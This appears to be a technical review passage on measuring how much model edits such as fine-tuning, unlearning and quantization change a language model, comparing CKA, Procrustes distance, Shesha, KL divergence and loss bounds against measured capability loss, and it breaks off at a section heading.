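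The output head computes the next-token probabilities from a single vector, the final-layer activation for the current token. If the edit did not change the head, the same vector gives the same probabilities in both models. So if the two models assign different probabilities after the same text, their final-layer activations on that text must differ.

The same reasoning works backwards through the network. A layer whose weights haven't changed produces the same activations from the same input, so a difference after it requires a difference before it, at the same token or an earlier one. This holds as far back as the output of the last layer that the edit altered. RMU, for example, alters three adjacent layers, so any change it causes in the model's answers must be present in the activations at the last of these layers and at every layer after it. A researcher who measured a layer before all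 three would find no difference, even if the edit had badly damaged the model.

This argument does not apply to an edit confined to the head, which changes the outputs but leaves every activation unchanged. A measure can also ignore differences that affect behaviour. In the two-neuron example, edits B and D each made half of the frozen readout's answers wrong, while CKA stayed at exactly 1.

### From different activations to the same outputs

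At most layers, a difference in activations does not imply a difference in behaviour, because later layers can discard it. If an edit shifts activations in a direction orthogonal to all the weights of the next layer, nothing beyond that layer changes. A change in the head can also cancel a change in the activations. Multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix $A$, and every token's vector in the head by $A^{-\top}$, leaves their dot products and therefore the probabilities unchanged. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple linear network in which the training procedure determines which such matrix the head has to undo. Two runs can then produce the same outputs even though the distances between their activations differ.

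Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that this is the only freedom at the final layer when outputs are exactly equal. The theorem requires that the activations and the head's token vectors each span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy when a model has far more tokens than dimensions. If the edit didn't change the head, $A$ can only be the identity matrix, so the outputs are exactly equal if and only if the final activations are.

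Nearly equal output distributions imply much less about activations than exactly equal ones do. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to matching their activations. They construct such models by rearranging the clusters of activations together with the token vectors, then lengthening the token vectors. Each model then gives its top token so much probability that the order of the remaining tokens hardly affects KL.

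KL divergence can be tiny even when the activations have really moved. Suppose the original model gives one token almost all the probability and gives two others one in a million each. The edited model cuts one of those two to one in a billion. The odds between the two unlikely tokens have changed a thousandfold, which requires a real movement in the activations, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000006.

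Nielsen and colleagues then define a different distance between output distributions, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. It gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. Closeness by this measure guarantees similar representations, unlike closeness in KL divergence. This mismatch between KL and representations also occurs in practice, at least in image classification, where they found models that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations.

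In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that hard tasks leave much less room for such differences. They consider two networks with no spare units that solve the same sufficiently hard task. If an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) matches the networks at the final layer, then affine maps also match them at every earlier layer, and even their individual units correspond.

The theorem's conditions limit what it means for an edited language model. When affine maps match two adjacent layers exactly, the theorem guarantees a match for at least the fraction of units that the task forces the earlier layer to use. If a set of reference texts needs only 400 of 4,096 units, the guarantee covers only about a tenth of the layer. The networks in the proofs are also simpler than transformers, the design behind current language models. The theorem is still a reason to compare outputs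 on difficult and varied material, because agreement on easy questions constrains the activations very little.

### What a perfect match guarantees

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two representations as representationally similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other contains. They are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains. When the input determines the answer, representational similarity implies functional similarity. The converse fails because two models can discard different details that the task doesn't need.

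To make this measurable, the paper restricts how the information may be extracted. A researcher chooses a family of maps, such as rotations or all affine maps, and finds the member that best reconstructs one table of activations from the other:

$$S(X \to Y) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert y_i - \psi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

The final score is the lower of $S(X \to Y)$ and $S(Y \to X)$. Both directions are necessary because one direction alone can miss a deletion. In edit C, which sets the small coordinate to zero, an affine map turns the original activations into the edited ones exactly, but no map recovers the deleted coordinate.

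The theorem shows that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity if the reconstruction is lossless in both directions and the family contains every combination of its maps. This guarantee does not extend to a score just below 1. Edit C scores 0.9999 with affine maps because the deleted coordinate held one ten-thousandth of the variance, but no readout can recover the lost information.

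The guarantee therefore holds when the Procrustes distance is exactly zero, but not when it is merely small. It also holds when CKA is exactly 1, because some combination of rotation, scaling and translation then maps one table onto the other. But in real data, researchers could not distinguish a CKA of exactly 1 from edit C's score. The paper treats CKA only as an empirical stand-in for its own score. On simple fully connected image networks, the two scores were closely related ($R^2 = 0.937$).

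The empirical check covered 58 trained image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, the researchers trained a "stitcher", a small map that feeds one network's activations into the later layers of the other, and then trained another in the reverse direction. They called a pair functionally similar if the stitched networks kept more than 95% of the accuracy. The share of functionally similar pairs approached 1 as the reconstruction score approached 1, but many pairs with low scores were functionally similar too. This pattern supports the theorem, but none of the models was a transformer or a language model, so it doesn't show how often either case occurs after fine-tuning.

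The choice of test also matters, because a test of broad categories can miss the loss of a finer distinction. In the same experiment, on a set of images with 100 classes in 20 broader groups, functional similarity was almost always at least as high for the groups as for the individual classes.

An edited model can pass a stitching test and still fail in ordinary use, because stitching adds a trained map that the model doesn't have. Edit D, the rotation, would pass perfectly even though it breaks the frozen readout, so the theorem guarantees no more than a successful new probe does.

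Stitched accuracy can also hide a change in how a network reaches its answers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, start from random noise and adjust it until one image network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. They train the stitcher on these artificial inputs and test it on real ones. Ordinary stitching had made networks that relied on different visual cues look alike, but this method scored them as clearly different. An edited model that keeps its benchmark accuracy by relying on a different cue could fail when that cue is absent.

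### A bound on the change in loss

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, derive a limit that holds for any amount of movement. It concerns the average loss per token, the quantity whose exponential is the perplexity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of final-layer activations, with one row per scored token, and let $H_0$ and $H$ be the output heads of the original and edited models. If $R_0$ and $R$ are the two models' average losses on these tokens, then

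$$|R - R_0| \;\le\; K_{\text{feat}}\sqrt{(r - r_0)^2 + 2\,r\,r_0\,(1-\Omega)} \;+\; K_{\text{pred}}\,\frac{\lVert Y(H_0 - H)\rVert_F}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Here $r_0 = \lVert X\rVert_F/\sqrt{n}$ and $r = \lVert Y\rVert_F/\sqrt{n}$ are the typical lengths of an activation vector before and after the edit. $\Omega$ is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

$$\Omega = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(X^\top Y)}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}.$$

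The proof uses a hybrid model that feeds the edited model's activations into the original model's head. Moving from the original model to the hybrid changes only the activations, and moving from the hybrid to the edited model changes only the head. The total change in loss can't exceed the sum of the changes in loss from these two steps.

The square root limits the effect of the activations. It contains the sum of a scale difference, $(r-r_0)^2$, and a shape difference, $2rr_0(1-\Omega)$, which exactly equals the mean squared activation shift. The feature term is therefore the root-mean-square L2 shift multiplied by a constant.

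The constant $K_{\text{feat}}$ is the greatest distance between any two tokens' vectors in the original head. It comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation *z*. If the correct next token is *y* and the model gives each other token *j* the probability $p_j$, then

$$\nabla_z \ell = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(h_j - h_y),$$

where $h_j$ is token *j*'s vector in the head. The probabilities in this sum add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't be longer than the longest difference $h_j - h_y$. Across seven models of about 8 billion parameters, Lin and Sun found values of $K_{\text{feat}}$ between 0.93 and 3.46. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 2.61, about a fiftieth of the constant that a standard argument would give.

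The head term measures how far apart the two heads' raw scores for the tokens are when both heads are applied to the edited activations. Its constant, $K_{\text{pred}}$, is $\sqrt{2}$ for every model. A difference between the heads adds nothing to the term if it lies only in directions where the activations have no component.

### How tight the bound is

Lin and Sun tested the bound mainly on quantized models, copies that store each weight with fewer bits. Every copy respected it, as a theorem requires, but by an enormous margin. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions:

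| Copy | Ω | Bound on change in loss | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (FP16) | 0.9999 | 6.1 | 0.0017 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.9989 | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 0.9299 | 136.7 | 0.1422 |
| 4-bit (FP4) | 0.9197 | 145.1 | 0.1306 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.9125 | 155.4 | 0.0750 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 0.7751 | 267.7 | 0.3658 |

For the 2-bit copy, the scale difference contributes about 24 under the square root and the shape difference about 9,000. The resulting bound is 268, more than 700 times the measured change. A model that guessed uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens would have a loss of only 11.8, so the bound is too loose to rule out any change of practical concern.

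The bound would be informative only for tiny shifts. To guarantee that Llama's average loss changes by no more than 0.1, a developer who freezes the model's head would have to keep the root-mean-square shift below 0.04, or 0.03% of the typical length of an activation. The shift in the 16-bit copy, which behaves almost identically to the original, is about sixty times that limit.

The bound is loose partly because the proof assumes maximum sensitivity for every token. In practice, the gradient is close to zero wherever the model confidently predicts the right token. The proof also adds up the sizes of the changes in loss on individual tokens, whereas in the actual average loss an increase on one token can cancel a decrease on another. Lin and Sun therefore recommend using the bound to rank variants of a model, which it does well in their tests, but not to estimate the loss.

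The limit applies to the reference inputs. It extends to new texts only if they come from the same distribution, and it then needs an added margin for sampling error. With 256 independent texts and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.17 times the largest possible change in loss on a single text.

### A frozen head, and a penalty on shape

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, trains small matrices added to a model's layers and normally leaves the head frozen. The head term is then zero, and only the activation shift remains. The same is true of RMU, which doesn't change the head either.

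The theorem also allows rotating the edited activations before the comparison, as in Procrustes distance. With a frozen head, the rotation makes the feature term smaller but generally makes the head term positive, because the unchanged head no longer fits the rotated coordinates. Lin and Sun therefore use the original coordinates in most of their experiments.

Since the shape difference is differentiable, a developer can also try to keep it small during training. Lin and Sun add a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

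$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \Omega).$$

They compute $\Omega$ on 32 fixed texts from the fine-tuning task that were kept out of the training data. None of the texts come from the benchmarks used to measure forgetting.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured the change in loss on five other benchmarks. Without a penalty, the average change was 0.843. The shape penalty reduced it by 19%, to 0.681. Replay, which trains on the same 32 texts in the ordinary way, reduced it by 9%. In a separate comparison, two methods that hold the weights near their old values gave average changes of 0.751 and 0.763, compared with 0.680 for the shape penalty. The penalised model learned the new task at least as well as the others, so learning less doesn't explain why it forgot less.

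This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the geometry and forgetting fell. But most of the benefit came from two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA, where forgetting was worst. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, replay led to less forgetting than the shape penalty did, even though the activations drifted further from their original shape. When Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on a different task, or used a Qwen model, the activations drifted less even without the penalty. In those cases, the penalty changed average forgetting by less than 10%, and in one case made it slightly worse.

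### Moving CKA while function stays the same

The freedom to change activations without changing outputs also makes it possible to manipulate a similarity score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider two copies of the same activations and move some of the points in one copy a distance *c* in a single direction. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the copies approaches

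$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_M\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where *q* is the share of points moved, $\bar{x}_M$ is their average before the move in the centred table, and *D* is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 reference texts, *D* is 50, and one text of average length moves. CKA then falls towards 0.007, although the other 999 activations are exactly where they were.

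In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved the representations of a group of images in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly to nearly zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and moved versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

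They then trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its original outputs. The targets included grids of scores that formed pictures of a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. The network's scores came to resemble these pictures closely, and its accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a related run, training raised the similarity between layers largely by shifting part of one class, the kind of movement the theorem describes.

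*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their activations became dissimilar by that score, but their outputs remained very similar. CKA between their gradients for next-token prediction also stayed high, which suggests that the training had lowered the CKA of the activations without much changing the function the models compute.

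These experiments prove that a low CKA doesn't establish a change in behaviour. Because the researchers deliberately optimised or constructed the change, the experiments don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning produces a misleading score. Davari and colleagues say that some of these transformations may never occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many models downloaded from the internet.

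The theorem is more relevant to unlearning, because RMU shifts the representations of hazardous text, which is close to moving a subset of the points. If a reference set mixes a few hazardous texts with many harmless ones, this intended effect alone could lower CKA sharply and look like widespread damage.

### Equal shifts, unequal harm

Suppose the head is frozen and three edits move a token's final activation by the same small distance. The first moves it along the gradient of the loss, which makes the correct next token less likely. The second moves it in the opposite direction, which makes the correct token more likely. The third moves it at right angles to the gradient, which barely changes the correct token's probability. The PRISM bound is the same for all three because it depends on the length of the shift, not on whether it helps or harms.

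A measure could account for direction by using the gradient, but computing the gradient requires the model's output probabilities and the correct next token, which are enough to calculate the loss itself. Lin and Sun make a similar point about their bound, because the run that yields the edited model's activations also yields its loss.

Whether larger shifts usually do more harm therefore depends on which edits people make. The 4-bit copies in the table are a reason not to assume that they do. All three keep the original head, so their bounds differ only because their activations moved different distances. NF4's activations moved 14% further than GPTQ's, but its loss changed about half as much.

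## Experiments in which the damage is planted and its size is known

Researchers can damage a model on purpose to test whether larger shifts usually do more harm. They increase the damage in steps of known size and record the distance from the original model and the loss of accuracy at each step. A good distance measure is sensitive, meaning that it rises when accuracy falls, and specific, meaning that it stays low when a change doesn't reduce accuracy.

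*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduced this way of judging distances. It compared CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant of CCA that weights directions by how much of a network's activations they account for. Most of its language experiments used BERT, an early transformer whose standard version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

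### Deleting components of a layer

Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a new probe on the remaining components to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones. A probe trained on the whole layer was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the average distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

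| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA crossed the threshold, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The reason is the weighting of directions. If $v_i$ is the variance along component *i* and *K* is the set of components that remain, then CKA between the full layer and the reduced one is

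$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in K} v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}} .$$

Suppose 10 of the 768 components hold 80% of the variance in equal shares, and the other 758 divide the remaining 20% equally. Deleting all 758 leaves CKA at 0.9996, because CKA depends on the squares of the variances. Procrustes distance depends on the variances themselves, so it starts to change after fewer deletions. Ding and colleagues scale both tables to size 1 and report the squared distance, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.21 in this example.

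Removing the largest component, by contrast, can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) built artificial activations in which the first component held most of the variance. Removing that component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.27 (the formula gives 0.28). CKA is therefore very sensitive to the few largest components and barely affected by the rest.

The 97% figure also depends on the threshold. Two BERT models trained from different seeds differ in many ways that an edited model and its original don't, so the distance between them is a lenient threshold for a before-and-after comparison. A researcher could set a lower one by measuring how far harmless fine-tuning moves the same model, and the CKA distance would then cross it earlier.

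### Different random seeds

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues used BERT models trained from different seeds. These models function similarly, so the seventh layer of one should resemble the seventh layer of another. PWCCA, however, placed the two seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer in the same network. CKA did much better: it gave a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between layers 7 and 4 or layers 7 and 10 of one network. Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five apart.

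So the measure that responded earliest to deleted components also responded most to differences that hardly matter. To score measures on both detecting deletions and ignoring such differences, Ding and colleagues collected many representations and used the most accurate one as the reference. They then computed the rank correlation between each representation's distance from the reference and its shortfall in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means that the distance ranks the representations in the same order as their shortfall in accuracy.

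| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

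### Accuracy on shifted data

The last three rows come closest to the problem of collateral change, because they test whole models on a different kind of text from the reference inputs. The first uses 100 copies of one BERT model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed of the fine-tuning changed. The copies were about equally good on ordinary test sentences. On sentence pairs that share words but where the second doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary sentences only, yet the distances still correlated with this difference in accuracy at about 0.5.

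That result is encouraging for finding side effects without writing a test for each. But the reference in this experiment is the copy with the best accuracy on the misleading sentences, and identifying it requires running the test that the distance would replace. ReSi, a later benchmark described in *From Layers to Networks* (2026), avoids choosing a reference by comparing every pair of models.

The distances did much worse when both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seeds varied. On numerical reasoning, the correlations for most layers were not distinguishable from zero, and for image networks tested on corrupted pictures they were 0.06 and 0.04. Ding and colleagues suggest that these models differed less in accuracy, or that two sources of variation are harder to handle at once. If the second explanation is right, edited models are an easier case, since they share their pretraining with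 the original.

Procrustes distance ranked near the top in most of these tests, and Ding and colleagues proposed it as a sound default. It did less well when Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the component and seed tests on two designs of image network, transformers and the older ResNets, and three datasets. In the component test, Procrustes distance had a higher rank correlation than CKA on all three transformers but a lower one on all three ResNets. In the seed test, its correlation ranged from 0.99 to not significant, while CKA's never fell below 0.86.

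The most consistent method in the repeat was a form of stitching. Its rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98 in every setting. Balogh and Jelasity fitted the map between the two layers by matching their activations, then measured the accuracy of the stitched network. Unlike a distance, this method requires labelled data.

### Noise, rounding and low-rank changes

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) applies the same idea to more recent language models and counts false alarms directly. It compares CKA and Procrustes distance with Raju's own measure, Shesha. Shesha's drift score is 1 minus the rank correlation between two tables, one for each model, of the cosine distances between every pair of reference texts. The software documentation, Shesha's *Drift Metrics*, gives the same definition.

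For the two-neuron edits, this score is about 0.02 for A (the harmless shift), 0.26 for B (the disruptive shift), 0.13 for C (the erasure) and 0 for D (the rotation). The erasure shows up far more clearly in this score than in CKA because ranks depend on the order of the distances, however small the differences between them. But four points give only six distances to rank, so a single change of order changes the score a lot.

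*The Geometric Canary* attributes Shesha's sensitivity to its response to rotations, but this can't explain the drift results. The version of Shesha that responds to rotations is a different one, which splits one model's neurons into halves and compares them. The drift score uses all the neurons, and Raju notes in *Geometric Stability* that a full table of cosine distances doesn't change under rotation.

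In the main experiment, Raju injected random noise at 51 levels into 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector. The measure of damage was again the accuracy of a sentiment classifier. Averages at some of the noise levels were:

| Noise level | Accuracy loss (%) | Shesha | 1 − CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
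| 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4 | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |
| 0.50 | 22.5 | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

The rank correlations with accuracy loss were 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes distance. A second experiment used 15 causal language models, which predict the next token, with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. According to the main text, it combined noise, quantization to 8 or 4 bits, and low-rank changes to the weights. The correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903. According to the appendix, the same three numbers came from noise alone, so it is unclear how much quantization and the low-rank changes contributed.

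These correlations are high, but the noise level itself would predict accuracy loss about as well, because the loss rises with almost every increase in noise. A harder test would compare models given the same amount of noise to see whether those whose activations moved further also lost more accuracy.

### False alarms depend on where the line is drawn

Raju called a case stable if accuracy fell by less than 1%, and counted how often each measure raised an alarm in stable cases. Across 124 observations with low-rank changes, Procrustes distance raised false alarms in 38.7% of stable cases and Shesha in 6.5%. Elsewhere the paper reports 44% for Procrustes distance and 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA, citing the same chart without explaining the difference. The first figures are safer to quote because they come with a sample size and a description of the cases. In both sets of figures, Procrustes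 distance raised about six times as many false alarms as Shesha.

Raju's explanation is that small disturbances in thousands of minor directions add up in Procrustes distance, whereas CKA gives those directions almost no weight and Shesha responds only if the disturbances change the ranking. Another, simpler reason is that Procrustes distance doubles when the noise doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, while the other two scores more than quadruple. For small changes, Procrustes distance is therefore by far the largest of the three, whatever the change does to the model. In the early-warning comparison on the embedding models, Raju applied the same 5% threshold to every measure. Procrustes distance crossed it at an average noise level of 0.04, where accuracy hadn't changed, while Shesha crossed it at 0.123 and CKA at 0.136.

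Choosing a separate threshold for each measure removes most of the gap. The standard summary is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen damaged case scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. For the low-rank changes it was 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes distance and 0.987 for CKA. With false alarms held to 5%, Shesha identified 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes distance 85.4%, so some difference may remain at strict thresholds. The six-fold difference in false alarms is still a good reason not to read every score as a percentage of change, but it isn't good evidence that one measure is six times more reliable.

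The same problem affects Raju's comparison of 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Shesha's average score was 25.1% and CKA's was 12.9%, which Raju describes as nearly twice the geometric change. But the two scores have different scales, and the comparison includes no measure of damage, so the larger number could reflect either greater sensitivity or more false alarms equally well. One pair consists of Pythia-1B and a "deduped" counterpart, which their developer trained separately on two versions of the same data, so it isn't a before-and-after comparison. This pair was the closest of the 23 by CKA and Procrustes distance.

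Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, address the lack of a common scale with a triplet index, which is the share of comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C" on which two sets of activations agree. A score of 0.8 means that they agree on 80% of the comparisons, and unrelated activations score about 0.5 whatever the number of neurons or inputs. A researcher would still have to find out how much disagreement is harmful.

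CKA can also raise false alarms when training changes a model's representations without reducing its accuracy. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju trained image classifiers with increasing amounts of a technique that favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights do. On a dataset with 100 classes, accuracy stayed between 77% and 78% throughout. Even the smallest amount lowered CKA with the ordinarily trained network to 0.77, and amounts up to twenty times larger left it at about the same level.

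### A probe as the measure of damage

The accuracy in *The Geometric Canary* comes from a logistic regression trained on the damaged embeddings. This classifier is in effect a new probe, so it would not detect a rotation like edit D. Because the classifier and the distances use the same activations, a high correlation between its accuracy and the distances is weaker evidence than a correlation between the distances and the model's own answers would be.

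Probe accuracy also depends heavily on how the researcher trains the probe. In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) tested two probes on identical embeddings of customers' banking questions. The first, trained on 2,000 examples with a fixed setting for regularization, which restrains the size of the probe's weights, scored 63.5%. The second, trained on 10,000 examples with the setting chosen by cross-validation, scored 92.05%. During a later round of fine-tuning, the weaker probe's accuracy rose by 14.6 points while the stronger one's stayed at about 93%. A researcher with only the weaker probe would have reported a large improvement that the stronger probe doesn't support.

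### Equal movement, unequal loss

Random noise may also be a poor model of a real edit, because it is unrelated to any task, while training changes the weights in directions that lower a loss. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning lowered CKA mainly in the later layers, in all four models it examined and on every task.

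Abdul Basit Tonmoy's main experiment compares noise and training directly. Tonmoy, of Wabash College, posted the study on a personal website in May 2026, and registered predictions for several of its experiments in a public code repository before running them. The main experiment makes six different edits to E5, a model that embeds texts so that a search engine can match queries to passages. Some of the edits continue E5's original contrastive training, which pulls a query towards the passage that answers it, others train E5 to fill in hidden words, and two are random.

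Tonmoy measured the movement by CKA and by neighbourhood preservation, the average share of a reference text's ten nearest neighbours that remain among its ten nearest after the edit. The outcome measure was search quality on MS MARCO, a set of web queries, and NFCorpus, a medical collection. Search, unlike a probe, uses the embeddings exactly as the edited model produces them.

| Edit | Neighbours kept | CKA | Change on MS MARCO (points) | Change on NFCorpus (points) |
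|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank change | 0.973 | 0.9998 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive training, low-rank | 0.597 | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in all weights | 0.570 | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 0.569 | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Hidden words, Wikipedia text | 0.479 | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Hidden words, MS MARCO text | 0.434 | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

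The first two rows are relevant to the low-rank changes in *The Geometric Canary*, which gives their rank and initial scale but no training task. Tonmoy matched the size of the random low-rank change to that of the trained one, layer by layer. The random change left nearly all neighbours in place, while the trained one displaced about 40% of them. Weight changes of equal size can thus affect the activations very differently, depending on whether their direction comes from training.

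Noise and contrastive training of all the weights are the two edits most closely matched in movement, with neighbourhood preservation of 0.570 and 0.569. On NFCorpus, noise lowered the score by 6.6 points and training by only 1.6. On MS MARCO, training lowered it slightly more than noise did, although neither loss was clearly larger than the sampling error. Two edits with nearly equal movement can therefore do different amounts of harm, and which of these two did more depended on the test.

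Tonmoy puts more emphasis on the last two rows, where training on hidden words did by far the most damage. The match is weaker here because these edits also moved the activations further. This weakens the argument, since a distance that predicts harm should be largest for the most harmful edits, so Tonmoy is wrong to call it the conservative direction. The losses are still out of proportion to the movement. Among the three low-rank trained edits and the noise, the largest loss on MS MARCO was almost eight times the smallest, while the largest movement, measured by displaced neighbours, was only 1.4 times the smallest.

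The distances are better at ranking the six edits. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between movement and lost search quality is 0.94 on each benchmark for both measures, as high as the correlations in *The Geometric Canary*. Tonmoy also recomputed both measures with NFCorpus passages as the reference inputs, and they then ranked the six edits in exactly the order of their effect on NFCorpus. Six cases can't establish a rule, but the improvement suggests that a distance works better when its reference inputs resemble the material on which damage might appear.

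A control experiment tested whether the hidden-word training did so much harm because Wikipedia text differs from web queries. The control trained on MS MARCO's own passages instead. Tonmoy had registered a prediction that the loss on MS MARCO would still be at least 5 points, and it was 10.2. The training objective was therefore enough to cause the damage without any change of subject matter, and a developer can look up the objective without measuring anything.

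In a repeat of the experiment on BERT, the larger change produced the better search results. BERT originally learned by filling in hidden words, and more training of that kind left 83.6% of neighbours in place and improved its NFCorpus results by 1.2 points. Contrastive training left 32.1% in place and improved them by 16.0 points. That training is meant to improve search, so the large change was intended and is not collateral damage, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed distance would still have flagged the better of the two models.

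Tonmoy concludes that these measures detect change but don't measure functional similarity, and that a developer needs either test data or knowledge of the training objectives to interpret them. Tonmoy makes an exception for edits of the same kind, where larger movement tends to go with larger effects. The stronger claim that the amount of movement is uninformative without such knowledge doesn't fit the E5 results, in which the distances ranked six very different edits almost correctly, though they predicted the size of the loss much less reliably.

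## Comparisons across many fine-tuning runs: which measure tracks lost capability

Tonmoy's six edits to E5 are too few to show which measure best predicts damage. The most direct comparison is in *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small network about 500 times with each of five training methods and tested several measures against the same loss of accuracy. KL divergence between the models' outputs explained nearly all of the variation in that loss, while activation shift explained little more than half.

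### A contest on digits and clothing

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and recorded how much worse it became at the old skill of recognising clothes. In the digit task, the network must classify a digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers designed the task this way because a language model can also usually answer correctly in many ways.

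Two of the five methods used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. The other three used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate answers it is given. For example, one SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Runs within each method differed in learning rate, learning-rate schedule and length of training.

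For each measure, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted one quadratic curve to forgetting across the methods. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure | Computed from | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation | outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | weights | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | weights | 0.58 |
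| L2 distance between output probabilities | outputs | 0.56 |
| Activation change, L2 | activations | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | activations | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 | weights | 0.34 |

Forward KL averages over the original model's probabilities, while reverse KL averages over the edited model's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. L1 measures add up absolute differences. Fisher weighting counts a change in a weight more heavily if the outputs are sensitive to that weight. The spectral norm of a change to a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch any input.

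The output measures used only pictures of digits, so KL tracked the loss on clothing without any clothing data. The Fisher-weighted measure did worse even though its weighting came from the old task.

The L2 distance between output probabilities tracked lost capability no better than the L2 activation shift did, so the choice of formula mattered at least as much as whether it was applied to outputs or activations.

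Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated KL. For each picture, they worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs. If the original network gave 4 a probability of 0.3, 8 a probability of 0.1 and the other even digits zero, these "oracle" labels would be 4 three-quarters of the time and 8 the rest. SFT on the oracle labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL isn't necessary for low forgetting. Manipulating KL gives stronger evidence than a good fit does, but the oracle labels probably kept the activations closer to the original too, so the experiment doesn't show whether forgetting depends on the change in outputs or the change in activations.

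### Why the activation shift did badly

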